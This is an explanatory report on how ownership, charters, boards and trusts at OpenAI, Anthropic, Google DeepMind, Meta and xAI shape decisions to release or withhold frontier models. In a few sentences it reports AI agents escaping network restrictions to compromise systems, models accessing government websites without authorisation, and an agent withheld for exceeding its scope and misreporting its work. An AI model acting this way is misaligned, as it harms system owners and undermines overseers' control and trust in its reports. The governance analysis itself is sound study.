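# How the governance of AI companies shapes decisions to publish, release or withhold frontier models and to deal with governments

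## The decisions, who makes them and how influence can be shown

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. Few companies train such models. The main ones in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and DeepSeek and Alibaba are close behind in China. These developers largely decide for themselves who may use a finished model, what the public learns about it and on what terms they deal with governments. The harm a model can do depends partly on those choices. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people lose control of a model depends in part on whether its developer is willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. Even without a legal requirement, a company's internal arrangements could make an executive stop when they are reluctant to,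 or go ahead when they would rather be cautious.

### Three kinds of decision

One kind of decision is which research findings, methods, test results and accidents a developer makes public. The most regular publication is the system card, a report that comes with a model and describes its tests, risks and safeguards. Outsiders can check a company's later claims against what it has disclosed, but disclosure can also reveal working methods to competitors and help attackers get round the safeguards. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) examines this trade-off category by category. Developers also decide when to disclose. OpenAI's models accessed Australian government websites and systems without authorisation in June 2026, and the public learned of it only in late September, according to KBC's *OpenAI scraps rollout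 of new model over safety concerns*.

Developers must also decide how widely to make a model available, which they can do separately from deciding what to publish. For example, Anthropic disclosed detailed benchmark results for its model Mythos, including a large gain in cyber capability, before it released the model.

Developers also deal with governments, which can be testers, regulators and customers. Anthropic and OpenAI gave non-public versions of their safeguards to the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which found ways through them. The companies used these findings to strengthen the safeguards. Regulators can demand such access, and a developer has to decide which rules to support. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei called in June 2026 for mandatory testing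 that would go further than President Trump's executive order on AI. Governments also buy the models, and the developer has to decide which uses it will sell them for. One government can hold all of these roles at once, so refusing it in one role may harm the company's dealings with it in another.

### The range of release options

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, replaced the simple split between open and closed with six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a similar scale with seven levels. Both scales describe what outsiders can do with a model. For decisions inside a company, it helps to divide the closed end further, because outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has shelved a model or its engineers use it all day.

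| Option | Who can use the model | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding | No one outside the company; staff may or may not go on using it | Everything, including releasing it later |
| Internal deployment only | The developer's own staff and systems | Change it, limit it or switch it off |
| Restricted access | Selected users, or all users without certain capabilities | Monitor use, widen access or end it |
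| General access | Anyone who accepts the terms, through an app or a programming interface | Monitor use, fix faults for everyone, block users |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the model's trained parameters | Publish a better version; it cannot recall the old one |

General access covers several of the finer steps. The image generator Midjourney v7 was available only in its maker's own application, while Claude 4 could also be used through other companies' software, and OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-5, or train it further for their own purposes. Open-weight releases also vary. Meta published the weights of Llama 4 under a restrictive licence, whereas a fully open release also includes the training code and data and sets no limits on use. In a staged release, the developer moves through the levels in the table by opening a model to larger groups in turn and observing each before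 deciding on the next.

The last row, open-weight release, differs most from the others. A developer that serves a model from its own computers can enforce rules and revoke access, an approach that *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) traces to earlier work on "structured access". Once the weights are public, anyone can copy them, and a motivated user can remove the safeguards, so a power to block an open-weight release is useful only before the release. Open weights also let researchers and poorer organisations study and adapt a model they could not afford to train. Defenders of such releases often argue from marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what would exist without it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that many small additions can add up to a large one.

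### One model from training to release

Suppose a developer starts work on a new model, M. Executives commit the computing power and the people. A board will normally have approved spending on that scale, and investors have supplied much of the money. Researchers choose the data and the practice tasks. These choices settle part of the answer to whether M should be released before anyone has asked the question. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Say No?* that a release is the last of perhaps hundreds of decisions, including earlier ones about which training environments to filter and which incidents to class as minor.

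Some months later M can write useful code, and the company's engineers begin to work with it. This is internal deployment, the use of a model for the developer's own work before or without release. Charnock and colleagues instead define it by task, counting any model that does privileged work inside the company, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can use the same model. Internal deployment matters commercially. Anthropic said it used Mythos widely in-house during the later stages of the model's development, and reported that the preview version increased its staff's productivity fourfold on average.

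Who approves internal deployment is much less clear than who approves a release. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that far less is known about how companies make this decision, and it cites researchers who suspect that formal procedures may be largely absent. Releases are public, but outsiders learn about internal use mainly when the company chooses to disclose it, as *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) observes. California now requires quarterly summaries of developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), it is an open question whether the European Union's AI Act applies to internal deployment at all.

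Next, safety staff test M against the company's safety framework, a published policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities the company looks for and what it does if it finds them. A framework usually sets capability thresholds, such as a level of skill at cyberattacks that makes stronger safeguards compulsory. Ziosi and colleagues report that some developers rule out releasing a model that reaches a threshold, while others attach a further set of protections to each level. Outside evaluators and government institutes may also test M. In the UK this testing is voluntary, so an official who dislikes the results can object but has no power to stop the release.

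The results go to whoever decides on release, typically senior executives. Safety staff make a recommendation, and a board committee may conduct a review. Some developers prepare a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the model is safe enough for a stated use. Investors don't usually take part, but everyone who does knows what they expect. If the decision-makers approve release, the company chooses an option from the table and publishes a system card. If they decide against it, the company may still use M internally.

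### What governance means

Organisational governance is the allocation of the power to decide, to block decisions and to remove the deciders, together with the information and incentives of those who hold these powers. The core of this definition comes from corporate law. In *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024) discuss the unusual structures of OpenAI and Anthropic and describe governance as centrally about who has power over decisions and who has power over the choice of decision-makers. In M's case, the chief executive might decide, a safety committee might be able to block the decision, and the board might be able to dismiss the chief executive. Company structures differ most in who chooses the board.

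A head of safety who can only recommend a delay has influence only if the chief executive listens. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish such advice from the power to stop the training or deployment of a system, as they do with publishing a concern. They add that different parties now hold the abilities to build, check and stop systems, with no structure connecting them.

The definition includes information because people cannot act on problems they do not know about. During 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal training and evaluations got round network restrictions and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engineers had noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand what it meant until an audit in July, so for about two months those with the authority to halt the runs did not know they had reason to. The definition also includes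 incentives because someone with a veto may not want to use it. American corporate law, especially in Delaware, requires directors to put shareholders' returns first when safety and profit conflict, although McDonnell and Rozenshtein note that courts leave managers considerable room for judgement. This makes it harder to credit a cautious decision to a company's special structure, since managers of an ordinary company could often have made the same decision.

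### How to tell whether governance changed a decision

A claim that a body influenced a decision has to pass three tests. Under the power test, the body must have been able to make the decision, block it or remove whoever made it. Under the use test, it must have used that power or credibly threatened to. Under the commercial test, the outcome must differ from what commercial interest alone would predict. The tests apply to influence in either direction, since an investor who forces an early launch has influenced the decision as much as a committee that delays one.

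Charters, bylaws and published policies provide much of the evidence for the power test, but the use test is harder to apply. Rosenbacke and colleagues call a stop authority that nobody has ever used or tested "a claim, not a fact". This seems right as a rule for awarding credit, but it can understate real influence. If staff know that a committee will refuse a certain kind of model, they may never propose one, and the committee will have no refusals on record, just like a committee that approves everything. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore give more weight to the number of decisions that changed after a challenge than to the number of stops, but companies rarely publish how many decisions changed.

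The commercial test requires a fair prediction of what a developer interested only in money would do. Such a developer would also hold back a model that embarrassed its customers, exposed it to lawsuits or made it a target for theft, rather than release it to everyone at once. It could meanwhile profit from using the model in-house. The best evidence of influence is therefore a decision that cost the company a good deal and brought it little in return. Two decisions from late 2026 show how hard that is to establish.

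On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that browses the web and uses applications by itself. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said in a statement carried by CBS News in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation, or for telling users what work it had done. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own researchers had voiced the concerns. Safety staff may have prevailed, but the public explanation doesn't show whether Jain's team could have stopped the release on its own authority or persuaded someone who could, so the power test is inconclusive. The case is weak on the commercial test, because an agent that exceeds its instructions and reports badly on its own work is also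 a defective product. Jain's statement suggests that OpenAI applies a stricter standard to models it ships than to models it uses. She said that the company wants development to be safe in both settings, but reserved the "extremely high bar" for shipping to users.

Anthropic's case came two months later, on 30 November, eleven days after the company's shares began trading. Amodei announced that it had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models and accepted what he called "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. He said that no incident had prompted the move. Taken at face value, the decision does well on the commercial test. It provides little evidence about governance, because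 Amodei runs the company. To show that a board or a trust mattered, we would need evidence that it pushed him to delay, or would have overruled him if he had decided not to.

Even the cost of the pause is disputed. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened that morning, whereas a costly pause would be expected to lower them. Tech Trenches' critical blog post, *Same Song, New Ticker*, gives a reason to be careful with that figure, because a major index was adding the stock at the close of the same day, which obliges index funds to buy. Anthropic had also disclosed a training delay of more than a month in its listing prospectus on 26 October, so part of the news was old. The post's main complaint is that outsiders cannot verify the pause. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start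 date or will see the new one, and Anthropic alone judges when the work is good enough to resume.

That complaint applies well beyond Anthropic. Boards and executives deliberate in private, and most of what outsiders know about their reasons comes from the companies. Some of these statements are more credible than others. False statements in a prospectus carry legal penalties and those in an essay mostly do not, which is why even the critical blogger accepts that Anthropic moved something. A statement is also more credible if it damages the speaker, or if it was written before the decision rather than recalled afterwards.

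The small number of companies also makes it hard to test whether a certain kind of board leads developers to be more cautious. Ideally, a researcher would compare dozens of firms that differ only in their boards, but there are perhaps half a dozen at the frontier, and they also differ in founders, wealth, strategy and country. Nor are they independent cases, because they watch and copy each other. Comparing one company before and after a change in its structure helps somewhat, but its models, rivals and finances will have changed over the same period.

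Decisions to release or withhold a model usually have several causes. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in the week after it paused training of its most advanced models and disclosed that its agents had entered government websites without permission. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. Researchers' warnings, fear of another incident, product quality and politics all gave OpenAI reason to withhold the model. Outside observers cannot tell from press statements how much each of these mattered. A record written before the decision, showing who objected, what they asked for and what changed as a result, would help them judge.

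## What ownership, charters and boards allow

At an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, the directors appoint the chief executive, and the chief executive or someone lower down decides whether to release a product. Anyone who dislikes a release decision can try to persuade the person who makes it or try to have them replaced by someone higher in that chain. Google, Meta and xAI have kept this structure, with founders holding most of the shareholder votes. OpenAI and Anthropic have each put a body with a public mission above the directors. Whether such a body could stop a model's release depends on who fills which seats and who can take away the body's powers.

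### The duty of a public benefit corporation

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both Delaware public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies with a public purpose in their charters. Their directors must balance three interests. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, lists them as the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the specific public benefit in its charter. Anthropic's charter commits it to building and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Delaware law does not weight or rank the three interests.

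A Delaware judge would not redo the balancing either. Under section 365 of the state's corporation law, directors satisfy the duty if they informed themselves, had no conflict of interest and reached a decision that some person of ordinary, sound judgement could approve. Suppose safety staff report that model M from the previous section is worryingly good at breaking into computer systems, and that three more months of work on safeguards would cost $5 billion in sales. Directors who never asked for the report would run a legal risk, but a board that reads it meets its duty if it votes to delay the release, and very probably also if it votes to go ahead.

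Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balance, and section 367 requires them to hold at least 2 per cent of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. At the offer price of $83, Anthropic's outstanding shares were worth about $1.1 trillion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), so 2 per cent would have cost some $22 billion. Since the listing, investors who together hold about 24,000 shares can sue. Most would presumably do so to protect their money, so they are more likely to challenge a delay than a release. Someone harmed by a model has no claim under these provisions.

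The law therefore allows a company to withhold a model but hardly ever requires it to. Anthropic has acknowledged that public benefit status lets directors weigh wider harms when they decide whether to deploy a system but does not make them directly accountable to the other people affected, and it gave this as a reason for wanting a trust as well. Disclosure also gives cautious directors some protection. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that Anthropic tells investors its public purpose may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities at the expense of near-term shareholder value. Shareholders who bought after that warning will find it hard to claim that a delay surprised them.

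Since 2020, Delaware has also let a company drop its public benefit status with the approval of the board and an ordinary majority of the votes, unless the charter sets a higher threshold. Elon Musk's xAI, which started as a benefit corporation in Nevada, gave up the status within about a year. Because the people who control the votes decide whether the public benefit duty continues, the structures added to it matter more than the duty itself.

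### OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later moved its commercial work into a subsidiary, which it finished converting into a public benefit corporation in October 2025 (Fortune, 2026). The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the new company, OpenAI Group. Microsoft held about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors the remaining 47 per cent. The Foundation also received a warrant, which gives it a right to more shares if the company's value rises more than tenfold over fifteen years.

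New share sales reduce those percentages, but control does not depend on them. The Foundation alone appoints the directors of OpenAI Group and can remove them at any time. Microsoft initially held a slightly larger stake than the Foundation but has no such right. The Foundation's board alone elects its own members.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California had a large say over OpenAI's new structure because they supervise charities, and the recapitalisation changed what a charity owned. Delaware's Kathleen Jennings issued a statement of no objection on 28 October 2025, and California's Rob Bonta signed a memorandum of understanding with the company. Both relied on commitments that go well beyond ordinary public benefit law.

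The most unusual commitment is that the directors of OpenAI Group must consider only the mission on questions of safety and security, and may not weigh shareholders' returns. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. On paper, this removes the three-way balance from decisions about dangerous models, but it leaves plenty of room for judgement. A director may sincerely believe that wide and early release serves humanity, and someone still has to decide whether a question is about safety or product quality. The faults that OpenAI cited when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra could have been classed as either.

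A second group of commitments concerns the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the Foundation's board. It oversees safety practice in the development and deployment of models. It can require safeguards, including a halt to a release, even when OpenAI's safety framework would allow the release. This gives it full authority to stop a release, which few other bodies at frontier developers hold in writing. In the GPT-6.1 Astra case, the committee would have passed the power test, but OpenAI's public statements did not show that it had used its power.

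The attorneys general also tried to make the committee somewhat independent of the business. Its chair, then the computer scientist Zico Kolter, must sit on the Foundation's board and may not sit on the company's. The chair can observe the company's board meetings and receives the same safety information as its directors. At first, nearly all the other Foundation directors sat on both boards, including Sam Altman, the chief executive. A board will rarely dismiss another made up largely of the same people. OpenAI promised that within a year at least two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, would not sit on the company's board. Two directors cannot outvote the rest, but they can object, ask for records and alert the attorneys general.

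OpenAI also promised to give advance notice of significant changes to its governance. It promised California that it would stay in the state and keep working to reduce risks to teenagers and others. Either attorney general can sue if OpenAI breaks a commitment, so OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, has a public official with standing to enforce its structure. But these officials have other work, face elections, and learn about most release decisions at the same time as everyone else.

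Fried, cited in Fortune, argues that the conversion did not solve OpenAI's underlying problem. His objection also applies to Anthropic, and knowing that company's structure makes it easier to judge.

### Anthropic's share classes

Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly on 26 October 2026 and amended it on 2 November, and its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, reports that the company set aside up to 20 per cent of the offering for retail investors. These investors got a share of the profits but almost no voting power, because the company divides profit and voting rights among five classes of stock.

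| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
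| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The general vote covers every matter put to stockholders as a whole, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose. The trust's share has no part in this vote, and the founders' 50.1 per cent has no part in choosing the trust's directors, so the two cannot be added together.

The founders' fixed majority of votes was a late addition to the prospectus. Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compares the seven drafts and found that the first left control with the trust and gave the founders no such majority. The majority added later has no expiry date, and sales of new stock cannot dilute it. The founders own roughly a tenth of the company, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, notes that each has pledged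 to give away 80 per cent of their equity. They would keep the same majority of votes after doing so.

No single founder controls that majority. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that each continuing founder has one vote on how to use the share, so with all seven, four must agree. If they cannot reach a majority, the share's votes are cast in the same proportions as the public's Class A stock, so the outside investors in effect decide. The number of founders required falls as founders leave, and with three left, two could direct 50.1 per cent of the general vote. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

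These rules make it easier for the founders to be cautious. On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised to take as long as necessary over training and deployment. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said in a message carried by Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Investors who dislike a delay can sell their shares, or sue on the weak grounds described above, but they cannot vote him out. The same rules would protect a founder who rushed out a model against advice. Only the trust, through the directors it chooses, would then have the formal power to act against him.

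### What the trust can do

The trust has five seats for trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. As of late October, four were filled. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by loops (2026) on the forum LessWrong, trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. The trust was meant to gain influence gradually. Its designers, Morley, Berger and Simmerman, describe in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* a power to elect a majority of the board "over time".

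Trustees do not vote on releases. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the prospectus denies them any authority over daily management or strategy. They also cannot dismiss Amodei. To stop a release, they would have to persuade their directors to overrule him or appoint directors who would. Either would take time, and the trustees would need to know that a decision was coming. The charter in force before the listing required Anthropic to tell the trust in advance about certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. But releases to customers are much more frequent than transfers, and what trustees learn about releases depends on what directors and managers choose to tell them.

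The trustees' expertise also matters. Anthropic describes them as people with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. None of the four careers above is in AI safety research, and Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. Generalists can judge whether a chief executive is honest with the board, but they will find it harder to tell whether a set of test results justifies a six-week delay.

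The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* names two directors as the members of the safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board: Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust appointed Narasimhan and almost certainly Liddell. Narasimhan's industry has long held products back until they pass trials. Under Delaware law, however, a board can take back the powers it delegates to a committee, so the two members could hold up a release against the chief executive only as long as the rest of the board let them. OpenAI's committee is part of the body that appoints the company's directors, and its power to halt a release is part of a commitment to two attorneys general.

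### A board of seven

The trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. The other three are elected in the general vote, where the founders have 50.1 per cent, so the founders fill all three seats as long as they agree among themselves. If each group elects people who share its views, the trust's directors have the four votes needed to stop the release of M.

If the three founders' directors vote together, they need only one of the trust's four directors to win a majority on the seven-member board. The trust's side can therefore lose a vote because just one of its directors has doubts, is loyal to the founders or has been badly briefed.

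Dismissing the chief executive would also take four votes. If Amodei, who is himself a director, left the room for the vote, a majority of the remaining six would still be four. The trust's directors could then dismiss him as chief executive but could not remove him from the board, because the founders' votes fill his seat.

Vacancies weaken the trust's position. Jay Kreps resigned in May 2026, and his seat, one of the trust's four, was still empty in early October. That left three directors on each side, and under the charter then in force the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. During those months the founders' side could in principle have won a vote without the support of any trust director. That side was less of a bloc then, because common shareholders had elected the two Amodeis and holders of voting preferred stock had elected the third director, Yasmin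 Razavi. The founders' new share lets them decide who sits in that third seat as well.

When neither side of the board has four votes, the default rule decides whether a model is released. A divided board can't stop a release if executives are free to proceed unless the board objects, but the same division would block the release if every model above some capability threshold needed the board's approval. Requiring approval would be a small burden for a cautious company, and it would strengthen the trust's directors more than speeches about their independence would.

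The published seat rules don't give the founders a veto over any of the four directors the trust elects, but the trust's majority could still depend on a director whom the founders accept. The prospectus says that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove the four, which leaves room for exceptions. Before the listing, loops pointed to a non-public voting agreement that the trust had apparently joined, and suggested that it might bind the trust in choosing directors. If it required the trust to fill even one seat with someone acceptable to both sides, that person would have the deciding vote whenever the two sides disagreed. Informal influence could have a similar effect. Anthropic has used an exemption for controlled companies to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder, on the committee that handles board nominations. Trustees who want a working relationship with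 the company will probably also avoid candidates whom its founders strongly dislike.

The trustees can remove a director who stops supporting them and appoint another. With four trustees in office, a two-to-two split would presumably leave the director in place. Using this power during a dispute would also be drastic, and the founders might respond by challenging the trust itself.

### How the trust can be overruled

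Ordinarily, nobody could take away the trust's powers without its agreement. Delaware law gives holders of a class of stock a separate vote on a charter amendment that damages their rights, and the pre-listing charter let stockholders convert the trust's stock into common shares only with the trust's consent. But when Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it described its failsafe provisions, which would let sufficiently large supermajorities of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the founders can now overrule the trust if the employees join them.

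This makes the employees' Class E shares more important than the phrase "limited matters" suggests. In a serious conflict, for example if the trust's directors dismissed Amodei, the staff might decide who won. Many of them joined because of the company's mission and might back a trust that was defending it. But they also own stock and owe their jobs to the founders and the managers the founders chose. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, nearly all the staff took his side. The trust is well protected against outside investors but much less protected against the founders and employees acting together, whose decisions it exists to check.

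There is a respectable case for being able to override a company's trustees. Fortune describes a paper on the "Ben & Jerry's risk", named after the ice cream maker that Unilever bought in 2000. Unilever agreed to independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. According to the paper, such guardians may hurt investors and also bring about the opposite of what they intended. Trustees who elect each other can become complacent, fall under someone's influence or be wrong about AI. If the company could never correct them, they would themselves hold unaccountable power. But Anthropic has given the power to correct its trustees to insiders. At OpenAI, the attorneys general provide a slow outside check on the Foundation.

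The trust will gain influence at Anthropic as founders leave, because the founders' share lapses and the trust's has no expiry date. The Standard reports that the board will then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so shareholders could replace the directors they elect only gradually. Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that someone with no commitment to the mission obtains the trust's share. Directors would still be bound by the charter's provisions on public benefit, but the law on those provisions would let them release almost anything as long as they had read a report about it.

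### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and has no outside shareholders and no independent board with power over its models. DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, reports to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who answers to Alphabet's board. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of the votes in Alphabet through shares with ten votes each, so they can elect the directors if they agree. DeepMind spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure after Google bought it in 2014, but Google ended the talks in 2021. Hassabis may have great influence over what his laboratory releases, but Pichai can take that influence away, and any internal safety council has only the authority that management gives it.

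Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive and chairman, and he holds a majority of the votes, again through ten-vote shares. The directors could in theory dismiss him, but he could then replace them. Legal 500 reports that a recapitalisation to preserve his control was challenged in Delaware's Court of Chancery in autumn 2026. A ruling against him could weaken his control of Meta, but it would pass power to other shareholders, who have no particular duty to consider the risks of dangerous models.

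xAI has belonged to SpaceX since February 2026, and SpaceX sold shares to the public that June. Musk runs the combined company and holds most of its votes. The merger also put xAI's models inside a business that launches rockets and satellites for governments, so directors now have many other reasons to support or resist him. After xAI gave up its benefit corporation status, no formal public purpose stood beside its duty to shareholders.

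A founder with a secure majority can shelve a finished model, lose billions and keep the job. A chief executive with restless shareholders may not dare to do that, so founder control does not in itself make a company reckless. But no one at these three companies could stop the founder. Anthropic's shareholders have similarly little power over Amodei and his co-founders, but someone else chose four of its directors.

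At the Chinese developer Alibaba, a partnership of senior managers has the right to nominate a majority of the company's directors. On paper this resembles Anthropic's trust, but the nominating power lies with insiders, and the partnership's declared aim is to preserve the company's culture. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, controls that company through his own holdings and his hedge fund. The Chinese state can intervene at both firms in ways not set out in any charter.

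The table below covers the five American developers and lists only those who could halt a release on their own formal authority. It leaves out advisers and outside testers.

| Developer | Who can block a release | Who can remove them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Chief executive | Directors of OpenAI Group, whom the Foundation appoints |
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee | The Foundation's board, which chooses its own members |
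| Anthropic | Chief executive | Four of seven directors |
| Anthropic | Four of seven directors | The trust for its four seats; the founders, if they agree, for the other three |
| Google DeepMind | Hassabis, or Pichai above him | Pichai can remove Hassabis; Alphabet's board can remove Pichai |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | The board, which he can replace |
| xAI | Musk | SpaceX's board, which he can replace |

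## What happened when formal control was tested

In November 2023 the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit used a board's strongest power by dismissing the chief executive, Sam Altman. He was back five days later, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him were leaving. No other frontier developer has had such a direct confrontation between a body with a public mission and the company's management.

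### The dismissal of Sam Altman

The nonprofit's board then had final authority over all of OpenAI, including the subsidiary in which Microsoft and others had invested. Its members chose their own successors, and as McDonnell and Rozenshtein note, no shareholders could elect them or sue them for breach of duty. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, held two of the six seats. The other four directors voted to dismiss Altman, and as a majority they needed nobody else's consent. They were the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

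The board told the public only that Altman "was not consistently candid" with it, and gave no examples. Much of the detail came out in 2026, in testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Sutskever had spent about a year gathering evidence for the board, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), and the radio station 97.9 WEVE puts the resulting document at 52 pages. Toner testified that there was no single cause, and Fortune (2026) quotes her describing a "pattern of behavior" that involved Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight.

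Two of the complaints concerned releases. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that Shivon Zilis, a former director, said the board had "voiced extreme concern" that OpenAI was releasing ChatGPT without telling it. According to Harrison Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* (2026), Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board, and that she did not believe this was true. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reports that Altman told the court there had been misunderstandings and he "was not trying to deceive the board". The dispute over candour affected the board's power over releases because directors cannot block a release they don't know about.

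Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied most of its computing power, but it learned of the dismissal only minutes before the public did. Within three days it had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Many also had money at stake, because investors had been about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion.

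Sutskever also signed the letter, and testified that he did so to keep the company from being destroyed. Murati, whom the board had briefly made chief executive, had serious complaints about Altman but wanted him to stay, and she pressed the directors for a fuller justification. She told the court that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart".

Altman returned as chief executive without his board seat. D'Angelo stayed on the board, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and the economist Larry Summers joined him. Taylor became chair. Microsoft had no right to appoint directors. Yet its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 possible directors and vetoed at least two, according to a press report that Askhoma reposted as *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. Nadella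 described this input as suggestions. Microsoft then received a nonvoting board seat, which it later gave up.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings, but not the full report. The firm concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust rather than to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that the directors had moved quickly, without warning the main people affected or giving Altman a chance to respond. Murati's testimony makes the distinction between trust and safety look less clear, because a safety review depends on executives being truthful about which models need one.

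### The power to leave

The directors kept all their legal powers throughout the crisis. They could have refused to reinstate Altman, and OpenAI would still have owned its name, contracts and model weights. But it would have lost nearly all the people who knew how to build its next model. Those people could have resumed their work at Microsoft, which had the computers they needed, a licence to much of OpenAI's existing technology, and directors who answer to ordinary shareholders.

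This put directors who cared only about the mission in a difficult position. According to the staff letter, the board had told executives that letting the company collapse "would be consistent with the mission". That could be true if the collapse ended or slowed dangerous work. But if the same team moved to Microsoft, the work would continue and the nonprofit would lose its authority over it. Reinstating Altman at least left the nonprofit in legal control.

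A board can dismiss a chief executive, but it cannot compel employees to stay, investors to keep paying or a supplier to keep providing computing power after its contract ends. The threat to leave is most effective when all three can go to the same place. Unlike an engineer who resigns alone and simply gives up a job, 700 engineers who resign together can move most of a laboratory to a rich company that is ready to employ them.

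OpenAI had lost a funder over control once before. In early 2018 Musk proposed taking a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary or folding OpenAI into his car company, Tesla, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). Altman and the other founders refused, worried in part about what would happen to his control when he died. Altman testified that Musk had said he might pass it on to his children (Gold and Delouya, *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI*, 2026). The founders kept control of OpenAI, but Musk left the board that year, and donations could not pay for the computing power they wanted. In 2019 OpenAI set up the for-profit subsidiary that took Microsoft's money. Having refused Musk, OpenAI came to depend on Microsoft, and that dependence helped to reverse the board's decision four years later.

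### DeepMind's attempt to leave Google

DeepMind's founders had no board of their own to appeal to during their long talks with Google about independence. When it bought the company, Google had agreed to set up an ethics board, but the founders wanted a separate legal status for DeepMind. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021, the year the talks ended, that one of their ideas was a structure that nonprofit groups use, because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain.

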